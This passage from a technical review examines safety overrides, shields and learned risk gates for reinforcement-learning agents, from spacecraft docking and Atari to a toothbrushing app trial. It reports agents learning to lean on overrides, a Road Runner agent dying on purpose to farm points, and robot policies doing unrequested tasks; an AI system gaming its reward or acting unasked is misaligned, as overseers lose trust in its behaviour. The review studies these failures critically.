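The ranking of the methods differs across other studies they review. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that failsafe replacement beat random replacement when an agent managed an energy system, the reverse of the result on the drone. In Brosowsky and colleagues' 2021 study of cruise control, training converged slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang (2022) got worse results from masking in a driving task, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

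### Training 880 agents with and without overrides

Comparisons between protected and unprotected agents are easy to get wrong. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published studies with the original code and reported the results in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Some studies had given only the safe method a narrower range of starting positions, or had tuned the settings only for that method. Others had let the simulation continue after a crash, so the unprotected agents also had to learn to recover from states that a real machine would not survive. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton and colleagues removed these differences. They don't name the studies, so readers cannot check the claim.

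For their own comparison they trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 set-ups. Each of the four override designs either handed control to a fallback controller, as in Simplex, or made the smallest correction that satisfied a control barrier function. Each also used either a safe set given by a formula or one that it worked out by simulating the fallback controller.

Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training agents. Two used no override, one with a penalty for breaking the safety limit and one without. The other three used an override, with either no penalty, a penalty for each intervention, or learning from the executed action instead of the agent's own proposal. The team trained agents in each of the five ways with both PPO and SAC, then tested each trained agent 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off.

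One task, balancing a pendulum, was tried only with Simplex and a simulated fallback. In the other tasks, set in two and three dimensions, a spacecraft had to dock with another 100 to 150 m away. It had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. On the way, it had to obey a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

These are the shares of runs in which PPO agents docked successfully in two dimensions:

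| Override used in training | No penalty, override on | No penalty, override off | Penalty, override on | Penalty, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, safe set from a formula | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Simplex, simulated fallback | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Barrier function, safe set from a formula | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Barrier function, simulated fallback | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

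In three of the four designs, agents trained without a penalty came to depend on the override. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

The docking rate alone understates how much the agents depended on the override. Agents trained under formula-based Simplex without a penalty still docked in 83% of runs after the override was removed, but they broke the speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps. Those trained with the penalty broke it about once per run. Agents trained under the other three designs broke it on roughly 150 steps per run even with the penalty, because they had learned to fly fast and let the override slow them down.

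Hamilton and colleagues say that whether an agent becomes dependent on the override varies with the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws in a training run. For each override design, they list a separate group of ten PPO agents that trained with a penalty for speeding and no override. These four groups should differ only by chance, yet when tested without an override in two dimensions, they docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs. Differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between designs are therefore weak evidence, though a fall from 96% to 19% is much harder to attribute to chance.

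The comparison between tasks needs the same caution. Penalised agents that trained under Simplex with a simulated fallback clearly depended on the override in the two-dimensional task. In the three-dimensional task, they docked in 89% of runs with the override and 92% without it, and hardly ever broke the speed limit.

Some of the overrides worked badly. Unpenalised agents under formula-based Simplex in two dimensions had an average return of −22.5 with the override on. A failed docking, a retreat from the target and a thousand interventions would together subtract less than four points. The rest of the loss must come from the speeding penalty, which is at least 0.1 per step. This override must therefore have let the craft exceed the speed limit on most of the steps on which it intervened, though perhaps only slightly.

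The barrier function with a simulated fallback had the opposite fault in three dimensions, changing the command on every step. Agents that docked in 80% of runs without it docked in only 3% with it.

A barrier function that works correctly can still intervene when there is little danger. In two dimensions, agents trained with a speeding penalty and no override exceeded the speed limit about once per run. When Hamilton and colleagues switched on the formula-based barrier function for these agents, it changed their commands on 135 of 794 steps. A barrier function's intervention rate therefore depends partly on how conservative the function is.

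Recording the executed action failed badly with PPO here too. PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps on the pendulum with the override, but only 65 on average without it. SAC agents trained the same way balanced the pendulum with or without the override.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without an override but with a penalty for violations was most effective. If exploration has to be safe, they recommend an override with a penalty for each intervention. The first set-up makes sense only in a simulator, where the violations the agent learns from do no damage.

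They also conclude that PPO benefits more from an override than SAC does, but the evidence for this is weak. The docking rewards were designed with PPO in mind, and no SAC set-up docked in more than 6% of two-dimensional runs. On the pendulum, both algorithms achieved near-perfect scores without an override.

### An agent that also chooses when to act

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (May 2026) tested an override on agents that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Holding a command for longer saves computing and communication, but a machine that is about to tip over needs a new command soon. The agent for a pendulum could hold a command for 0.05 to 0.4 seconds, while the agents for a cart balancing a pole and for a drone moving in a vertical plane could hold one for 0.04 to 0.32 seconds.

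Before each command takes effect, the override uses simplified linear equations to predict the tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the tilt would be too large, a standard feedback controller acts instead, and the agent chooses again after the shortest possible interval. The agent loses 100 points for each intervention.

Haroon and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. Some agents trained with neither the override nor its penalty. Others had only a soft penalty, whose size rose while the share of predicted violations was above 1%. The table gives the average interval between commands, in seconds, for the best version of each agent saved during training:

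| Task | Override | No override | Soft penalty | Share of steps over the tilt limit with the soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 8% |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0% |
| Drone in a plane | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 | 35% |

Agents trained without the override acted more often but controlled the cart and drone less well. The cart strayed about twice as far from its target as it did with the override, and the drone three times as far.

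Each figure comes from only three training runs, and choosing the best saved version makes the results look better. By the end of training, the average interval with the override had dropped to 0.150 seconds for the cart and 0.151 for the drone. The soft-penalty agents also got worse, and on the pendulum they exceeded the tilt limit on 43% of steps, with very large differences between runs.

Because Haroon and colleagues removed the override and its penalty together, their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The penalty may well have caused much of the difference, as it did in the docking task. They also state that the override allows no violations "by construction", but as they explain in their appendix, the proof covers a combined measure of the machine's deviation, which can shrink while the tilt briefly grows.

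The agents without an override had trained without one from the start, so this experiment measures what an override adds to learning, not what happens when an operator removes one later. The best agents triggered their overrides on only 0.04% to 2% of steps, but a further test with one of the cart agents suggests they may still have needed them. When Haroon and colleagues made the simulated machine 30% lighter, the override acted on 14% of steps, and every run still finished safely. An operator who had removed the override because it rarely acted would have left this agent without it when the load changed and the agent needed it.

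### Why the results differ

The table lists the main results for each type of override, including those for the strategy game and the walking robots from the section on learning. The docking results are for PPO agents in two dimensions that received a penalty for each intervention.

| Override and task | Learning speed | Result with the override on | Intervention rate | Result with the override removed |
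|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, drone and a hostile second drone | Much faster than with no shield | Similar reward to no shield | Not reported | Not tested |
| Mask, strategy game on the largest map | Reached the target in 18% of training | Score of 40 | None, since the mask acts before the choice | Score of 17.4 |
| Random replacement, hovering drone | Similar to no override, or faster | −0.18 | 8% | Not tested |
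| Projection, hovering drone | Similar to no override, or faster | −0.24 | 37% | Not tested |
| Simplex with a formula, docking | Similar to a speeding penalty alone | 88% docked | 0.2% | 89% docked, almost no speeding |
| Barrier function with a formula, docking | Earlier success than Simplex, but lower return | 93% docked | 39% | 80% docked, frequent speeding |
| Recovery controller, four-legged Ant | Not compared here | Reward of 2,698 | Close to zero by the end | Reward of 3,124 |

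In the studies by both Krasowski and Hamilton, agents usually learned better when the override replaced a dangerous action completely than when it made the smallest possible correction. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that Simplex exposes the agent to more varied situations because it doesn't intervene until the last moment. A small correction also leaves the machine close to the edge of the safe set, where the agent will soon need another. After training, an operator may still prefer small corrections, because a sudden handover to emergency braking is hard on passengers and machinery.

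The studies reach different conclusions about which learning algorithms suit an override. Hamilton and colleagues favour PPO, but in the work on timing, PPO failed. Its agents either always chose the shortest interval or constantly triggered the override, and the best pendulum agent averaged about 0.09 seconds between commands, compared with 0.397 for DQN. The size of the penalty may partly explain the difference. In the docking task, each intervention deducted 0.001 points, and a good run earned about 2. In the timing task, each deducted 100 points, more than five times the maximum reward for a single step. Haroon and colleagues argue that such rare, large penalties are easier to learn from with methods that store and reuse old experience, which PPO does not do.

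Studies also differ in whether they penalize the agent without an override for violations. Without a penalty, that agent has no incentive to avoid them, so almost any override looks good by comparison. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents with neither an override nor a penalty broke the speed limit on more than 125 steps per run, and a penalty alone reduced this to about one. The override's contribution is its advantage over an agent trained with a penalty, and in most of the docking experiments that advantage was small or absent after training.

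### What small simulations leave unknown

The pendulums, carts, drones and spacecraft in these experiments have between two and twelve state variables, and the agents observe all of them accurately. A robot that works from camera images has more variables and can't observe them all accurately. Computing the override also takes longer as the number of variables grows. Krasowski and colleagues describe their safe set by its flat faces so that all three overrides can use it, but they say that converting the set to this form takes too much computation for systems with many more variables.

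Most of the simulations left out sensor faults, delays and wear. Wear could change the ranking, because an override that alters 39% of an agent's commands might shake a real thruster or gearbox, and none of the scores measured this. Most set-ups had between three and ten training runs, enough to detect a large average effect, but they may miss the occasional agent that depends completely on its override. Some of the timing results, including those for PPO, come from a single run per setting.

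A successful test can also leave the override untested. Haroon and colleagues trained an agent to fly a drone in three dimensions, with twelve state variables. The override never triggered in their tests, even when the drone was 30% heavier or lighter than in training. But the fallback controller is unstable at the update interval they chose. According to their calculation, a small deviation in the worst direction would grow by about 19% with each update and be almost six times as large after ten updates, or 0.4 seconds. If a gust tilted the drone far enough to trigger the override, the fallback controller might make the tilt worse.

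## Tests of gates that use learned risk estimates and thresholds

Most physical dangers are harder to describe with equations than the motion of a pendulum or a docking spacecraft. For example, engineers can't calculate exactly when a robot will bend the contacts of a USB plug or when one more box will topple a stack. A gate for such a danger compares a learned estimate of the risk with a threshold. No proof guarantees that the gate is safe, so its value depends on two measured error rates: how often it lets an unsafe action through (a miss) and how often it stops a safe one (a false alarm).

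### Choosing the threshold from costs

Suppose that blocking a safe action loses $B$ and allowing an unsafe one loses $C$. If an action is unsafe with probability $p$, allowing it costs $pC$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)B$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{B}{B+C}$$

If a needless stop costs €1 and a crash costs €999, the gate should block every action with a crash risk above 0.1%. The costs determine this threshold, whereas someone has to choose the risk limit of a probabilistic shield.

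The formula holds only if blocking removes the danger. If the fallback prevents only half of the accidents, blocking avoids only half of $C$, and the threshold rises to about 0.2%. In the simulations by Daneshmand and colleagues, 8.7% of recovery interventions on the four-legged Ant still ended in a fall.

Unsafe actions are usually rare, so even an accurate gate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are unsafe, and that a strict gate catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones. It stops about 200 safe actions and lets through half an unsafe action on average, or one in every two such batches. A looser threshold might catch 80% and wrongly block 0.5%. The average losses per batch, with $B$ at €1, are:

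| Gate | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked | Loss if $C$ is €50 | Loss if $C$ is €999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | €500 | €9,990 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 200 | €225 | €699 |
| Loose | 2 | 50 | €150 | €2,048 |

The strict gate raises about 21 false alarms for each real one, but it is by far the best choice when a crash costs €999. It is worse than no gate if an unsafe action does less harm than about 21 needless stops.

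### Copying people's decisions

A risk estimate can come from a classifier trained on people's decisions to block dangerous actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours per game, one of the researchers watched the slowed-down game frame by frame and replaced any action that would cause a "catastrophe", and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to copy these decisions and took over at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. To avoid missing dangerous actions, the team suggests starting with a very low blocking threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

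The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents overseen by the Blocker caused none. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

The method failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of that level, which earns more points than struggling with the next one. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker failed to detect the danger there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths then fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared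 with 50 without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

$$\text{time per frame}\times\text{frames per catastrophe}\times\text{catastrophes needed}$$

For Pong, a person had to watch for a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). This was short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. If the agent had already learned to avoid the catastrophe zone, it would have attempted one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

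They also measured whether a trained Pong agent still needed its Blocker, by counting how many catastrophes it attempted per game:

| How the agent acts | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Takes the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent made no further attempts at catastrophic actions when it ran deterministically with learning turned off. When it kept learning, the deterministic agent attempted more catastrophes than the one that sampled its actions. The team attributes this to forgetting. As training continued, the probability the network gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The deterministic agent may have made more attempts because it repeats a mistake at every opportunity once the network prefers it. An agent that keeps learning therefore still needs its gate after it has learned to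 behave well.

Later methods are designed to use people's time better. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how novel and how risky a situation is. RLIF treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction does not have to be close to optimal. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, and keeps a person only as a backup.

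### Safety critics

Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. A car on ice needs an earlier warning. A safety critic provides one by estimating how likely an action is to lead to a violation later. It learns from recorded steps, each with a label $c$ that is 1 if the state breaks the limit and 0 otherwise. Its recursive equation is

$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

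where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. A violation has a value of 1. The state before it gets a value from it, the state before that gets a slightly smaller one, and so on, so that the warning spreads backwards through the data. The factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it fades.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses such a critic to switch between a task policy and a recovery policy. When the critic's value for the proposed action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy, which learns to choose actions with low critic values, acts instead. The researchers first train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations that they cause on purpose, for example by steering a robot into the nearest obstacle. The critic and the recovery policy then keep learning from the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies.

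The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.35, depending on the task. They apply to discounted probabilities, which count a violation less the further away it is. In one navigation task, the threshold was 0.3 and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.8. A violation that is certain to happen in five steps then has a value of $0.8^5=0.33$, just over the threshold. On a physical robot, the threshold was 0.05 and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.55, and $0.55^5$ is also just over the threshold. Both gates therefore react to a certain violation five steps ahead, although one threshold is six times the other. An engineer cannot use $B/(B+C)$ directly as the threshold here, because that formula is for undiscounted probabilities.

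Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, guided only by camera images, it scored three times as high, with three training runs per method. This ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred, so 1,000 successes with 100 violations score about the same as 100 successes with 10.

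They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. If it was, the critic had noticed the danger, perhaps too late, and the recovery failed. If not, the critic had missed it. These are the shares of violations with the recovery policy in control, for a recovery policy that reacts directly and for one that plans with a learned model:

| Task | Direct recovery | Recovery by planning |
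|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 95% | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Physical robot, guided by camera | 0% | Not tested |

In the maze and in ordinary block lifting, a better recovery policy would prevent more accidents than a better critic. On the physical robot, the critic missed every danger that ended in a violation, so no recovery policy could have helped.

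The experiments also support the theory on recording overridden steps. On these steps, Recovery RL records the action the task policy proposed. When the researchers recorded the executed action instead, the agent hardly ever completed the block task.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tackle misses by making the critic pessimistic. Their training rule raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. If an action's estimate is above the threshold, the agent draws again from the same policy, up to 100 times. If no draw passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Redrawing needs no recovery policy, but it works badly when the policy mostly proposes risky actions. If only 1% of the policy's draws would pass, all 100 fail 37% of the time, and the agent then takes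 an action above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the agent's recent record:

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\text{recent failure rate})$$

where $\chi$ is the acceptable chance of failure per run. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=3\%$ and recent failures at 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If recent failures exceed 3%, it becomes negative and no action passes, so the agent always takes the least risky draw.

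In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, with four training runs each, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with $\chi=0$, the agent failed quite a few times, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of failure, but they concede it cannot precisely account for this early error.

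*RECREG* (2026) keeps the division between a task policy and a backup policy. It allows the task policy to act only where the backup policy alone could keep the risk low, so the permitted region grows as the backup improves. In Recovery RL, by contrast, the estimated risk depends on both policies and shifts whenever either changes.

### Unfamiliar actions and gates on uncertainty

During exploration, an agent tries new actions, which may be unlike any in the data the critic learned from. The critic still produces a risk estimate for such an action, and nothing in ordinary training makes that estimate high.

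Learning can also steer the agent towards the critic's mistakes. Suppose a gate recognises 950 of 1,000 kinds of unsafe action. If one of the other 50 earns extra reward, the agent will learn to choose it repeatedly. A gate that missed 5% of unsafe actions in testing can then miss nearly 100% of those the agent attempts in use. The Road Runner agent's corner was a mistake of this sort. Choosing the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk causes a milder form of the problem, because it favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

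Comparing several critics can show where data is lacking, because critics that start from different random settings or learn from different samples tend to agree on familiar actions and differ on unfamiliar ones. If two critics both estimate the risk at 50%, the outcome may really be a coin toss. If one estimates 10% and the other 90%, their average is also 50%, but they probably lack data. *SHORE* (Shi and Majewicz Fey, 2026) measures this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is 0 in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

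Critics trained on similar data can make the same errors, so their agreement does not prove that a risk estimate is accurate. In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, an agent with a group of critics eventually had almost no failures, but the agent with a single pessimistic critic reached that level much earlier. Running several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, also delays each decision.

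Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, avoid the delay with a critic that produces both a risk and an uncertainty in one pass. Besides its risk estimate, the network outputs three numbers that describe how much evidence supports it, and the uncertainty is

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $\nu$ acts roughly as a count of supporting observations, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much the target values vary. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, the uncertainty is 1 when $\nu$ is 1 and 0.02 when $\nu$ is 50. Training penalises the network for assigning strong evidence to wrong predictions. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, the gate blocks the action and a recovery policy trained on human-guided escapes takes over.

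Shithil and Liu tested the method on two simulated manipulation tasks and a real robot arm inserting a USB plug. It led to 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based learning, which usually relies on predicted risk alone. They offer no formal guarantee. The recovery policy also learns from the critic's risk estimates, so an error in the critic can affect both the decision to intervene and the recovery that follows.

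Like the cautious shields in simulation, a gate on uncertainty can keep harmless actions blocked merely because the agent has never tried them.

### Thresholds from held-out data

Engineers who use learned filters often pick a threshold by hand. Conformal prediction replaces that guess with a count. The engineer collects $n$ scores from runs that were not used in training, sorts them and sets the threshold at position

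$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. With 99 scores and $\alpha=5\%$, this is the 95th smallest. A new score from the same source is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the order, and only five of them lie above the threshold.

The choice of runs determines which error the method limits. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the highest score from each successful run, which limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm. Limiting misses instead requires scores from failed runs. A 5% limit takes at least 19 failed runs, and a limit of one in 1,000 takes at least 999. Nobody can collect that many outside a simulator if the danger destroys the machine.

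*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this method to set the threshold for a fallback controller on a robot that might spill a bottle. The guarantee requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. An agent that is still learning breaks this condition because its later runs come from a different policy. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the threshold during operation based on observed prediction errors.

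### A threshold that follows traffic

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts the threshold for a simulated car to the traffic and to a safety budget. Each step has a cost that rises as the car gets too close to others. The threshold on that cost is

$$\tau_t=\frac{\text{budget left}}{\text{steps left}}\times g$$

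where $g$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the car has spent 8 by the halfway point, it drops to 0.04, and a $g$ of 0.5 in dense traffic would halve it again. When an action's cost is above the threshold, the car takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

If the cost estimates are right and some action is always below the threshold, the total cost cannot exceed the budget. But the threshold rises when the agent leaves budget unused. A car that has incurred no cost after 90 steps may incur a cost of 1 on the next one, ten times the original threshold, although the road is no safer than before.

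Across four driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 without the gate to 0.0069 with it, a reduction of 91.6%. Tomashevskiy compared the gate only with no gate. A fixed threshold might have done as well, so the result does not show that adapting the threshold helps.

The detailed figures also look unreliable. In the merging task, the unprotected car's collision rates in three kinds of traffic are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and its minimum distances are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. The standard deviations of the two measures are identical. Independent measurements would not share digits like this. A misplaced decimal point in 0.0254 would explain why the car seems to collide least in the most changeable traffic. Someone needs to repeat the experiment before an operator relies on the 91.6%.

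### A threshold set by sampling noise

Some robots choose their actions with a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six such policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every one of 200 runs, and five often completed a task nobody had requested.

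The gate checks whether the instruction affects the robot's plan. Before the robot moves, the policy plans a short series of movements for the given instruction and another for an empty one, using the same random seed for both. If the two plans are nearly the same, the robot holds still.

The threshold for "nearly equal" is based on how much a policy's plans vary through randomness alone. For each policy, the researchers took 50 starting positions and planned the same task ten times from each, with different random seeds. Comparing every pair of plans from the same position gave 45 distances per position, or 2,250 per policy. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these distances.

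The gate worked for five of the six policies. For those five, it held the robot still in at least 96% of runs with an empty or meaningless instruction and wrongly stopped 0% to 5% of runs with a real instruction. For one of them, the threshold was 1.18, the typical distance for "do something" was 0.23, and the typical distance for a real instruction was 2.67.

With the sixth policy, π0.5, the gate wrongly stopped 22% of real instructions and wrongly let through 10.5% of runs with "do something" and 34% with "xxx". The share of tasks completed correctly fell from 96% to 73.5%. The 95th percentile describes only how much plans vary at random, so it does not ensure that real instructions lie above the threshold, and for π0.5 many lay close to it. Jang and colleagues conclude that engineers must validate the gate separately for each trained version of a policy.

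Even a gate that passes this test detects only whether an instruction changes the plan, not whether the task is possible or safe. Without a gate, two of the policies completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs when given impossible requests such as "paint the cabinet red."

### A gate on the risk estimate itself

An untrained risk estimate is little better than noise, so Shi and Majewicz Fey gate the estimate itself. Their agent packs boxes into a bin, and a neural network predicts whether the stack will hold after each possible placement. The prediction has no influence until the network can tell collapses from stable placements well enough on held-out data. Its influence then grows over 100,000 steps.

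The test uses AUROC, the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen collapse as less stable than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gate opens if AUROC reaches 0.8 on a test set with at least 50 collapses. With only 50 collapses, the measured AUROC can easily be off by 0.07 in either direction.

An AUROC of 0.8 is far too low for a strict gate on individual actions. If the scores of stable and unstable placements follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of collapses would also block about two thirds of the stable placements. The strict gate in the cost example, with 95% caught and 2% wrongly blocked, would need an AUROC of about 0.996. Shi and Majewicz Fey therefore use the prediction to make risky placements less likely and less valuable, but do not forbid them.

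A network can also rank every placement correctly and still give the wrong probabilities, for example by putting every risk ten times too high. If 1% of placements collapse, however, a network that always predicts a 99% chance of stability is right on average but cannot rank anything. In the trained system, the AUROC was 0.85, but the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 4 percentage points. Only about 1% of placements collapsed, so an error of that size would make a cost-based threshold of 1% or less meaningless.

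On a demanding set of 60 boxes, the methods compared as follows, with three training runs each:

| Method | Bin volume filled | Collapses per placement | Runs ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOPT, which must pack the next box as it arrives | 58.8% | 0.63% | 26% |
| GOPT+, which can choose among five boxes and turn them | 71.5% | 1.20% | 61% |
| SHORE, with the same choices as GOPT+ | 73.4% | 1.03% | 53% |
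| OL Mask, which forbids placements it predicts to be unstable | 24.2% | 5.69% | 99% |

SHORE packed much more than GOPT but had more collapses. Its advantage over GOPT+ was small, and the difference in collapses per placement was within the variation between training runs. OL Mask shows that a learned filter can forbid actions outright and still miss most of the danger, although its network and choice of box orientations also differ from SHORE's.

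The same learner without stability predictions eventually packed about as much as SHORE, but it needed about a million steps to fill 73% of the bin, which SHORE did in 400,000. None of the experiments removed the AUROC test while keeping the predictions, so the test's contribution is unknown. Once the gate opens, it stays open even if the network's AUROC later falls below 0.8.

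## Records of learning agents in live use

A gate or fallback that passed its tests can still fail in service because a server crashes, a message arrives late or two programs have different records of who is using the system. Published records of agents in live use describe ordinary faults like these much more than accidents caused by exploration noise. The most detailed records come from health apps, where a bad action is an unwanted message on someone's phone. Records from roads and computer networks contain less about failures, although mistakes there can do more harm.

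### A toothbrushing app that kept learning

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient used an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before the patient's usual brushing time, a learning agent decided whether to send an encouraging message. That comes to 140 decisions per patient and about 11,000 in all.

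The agent learned throughout the trial, updating one shared policy every Sunday with data from all participants. It used Thompson sampling, which chooses actions at random as policy-gradient methods do, but is not one of them. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for the benefit of a message in each state, and the chance that it sends the message roughly matches the chance that the benefit is positive. If 70% of the plausible values are above zero, it sends the message about 70% of the time. Its choices therefore become less random as evidence builds up.

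The reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for messaging people too often, since someone who gets too many messages may start to ignore them. The penalty discouraged frequent messages but did not prevent them.

### Why the team kept the policy random

Without limits on its probabilities, Thompson sampling would eventually choose the same action almost every time in a state it had learned well. The Oralytics team prevented this by keeping every probability within a range that excluded 0 and 1. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the team did this so the agent could keep learning and researchers could measure afterwards whether the messages worked.

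To measure the effect of a message, researchers need occasions in the same state with and without one. If the agent sends it with probability $p$ on $n$ independent occasions, and brushing varies equally in both groups, the standard error of the measured effect is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

For 1,000 occasions, this gives:

| Probability of a message | Occasions without a message | Standard error compared with a coin flip |
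|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 |
| 80% | 200 | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 100 | 1.67 times |
| 99% | 10 | 5 times |
| 100% | 0 | No estimate possible |

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes an early design for Oralytics that kept the probability of each action between 10% and 90% in simulation. *reBandit* (2024) uses limits of 20% and 80% for MiWaves, an app that helps young adults reduce their cannabis use. With those limits, the measurement is almost as precise as if a coin flip chose each action, and the agent can still choose the better action up to four times as often as the other.

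The limits reduce the average benefit of helpful messages. If a message adds ten seconds of brushing in some state, sending it 80% of the time adds only eight seconds on average. This loss is small, and an unnecessary message does little harm. The same rule would be unacceptable for an emergency brake, because the vehicle would fail to brake one time in five.

Limiting the probability of sending a message does not limit the number sent. At 80%, a participant still has a 4.4% chance of receiving a message on all 14 occasions in a week. The Oralytics staff therefore checked the number of messages every day and contacted the engineers if it was too high or too low. An automatic cap would have been stricter, but once a participant reached it, the probability of another message would have been zero, and researchers could not have used the later occasions to learn about the messages' effect.

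### How often the fallbacks acted

The team could not fix the agent's design whenever something went wrong, because clinical trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their methods in advance, and improvised changes make the results hard to interpret. The engineers therefore specified three fallbacks before the trial began.

Every morning, the server made a schedule of messages for the next 70 days. For the current day, it used the latest data. For the following two weeks, it reused the last known brushing record and assumed that the participant had not opened the app. After that, it chose at random, with even odds, whether to send each message. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had received. If the server could not compute a schedule from the policy, it made the whole schedule at random, with the same even odds. If new data were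 missing or malformed, the server stored them but did not learn from them.

Trella and colleagues published a dated log of the faults that triggered these fallbacks. Adding up its entries gives the following totals, where one participant affected for one day counts as one participant-day:

| Fallback | Days on which it acted | Participant-days affected | Share of all 5,530 participant-days |
|---|---|---|---|
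| Follow the last schedule on the phone | 4 | 94 | 1.7% |
| Make a schedule from coin flips | 3 | 7 | 0.1% |
| Leave the data out of learning | 8 | 8 | 0.1% |

Most of the total comes from two failures of the agent's server, in November and January. Each affected 23 or 24 people for two days. Five entries in the log are dated after the trial ended, evidently because someone wrote 2024 instead of 2023.

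This log is unusually detailed, but it leaves out one common reason for using an old schedule. The app fetched a new schedule only when the participant opened it. Someone who ignored the app for three weeks would have received messages chosen by coin flip, even if the software worked correctly. The people least interested in the app were therefore the most likely to receive messages from an outdated policy.

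Unlike emergency braking, these fallbacks continue to act, choosing actions at random. If the server had stopped all messages during a failure, participants would have lost their treatment. A coin flip keeps the treatment going, and it is a good fallback only because both actions are safe. Researchers can still use the data because they know the probability of each action.

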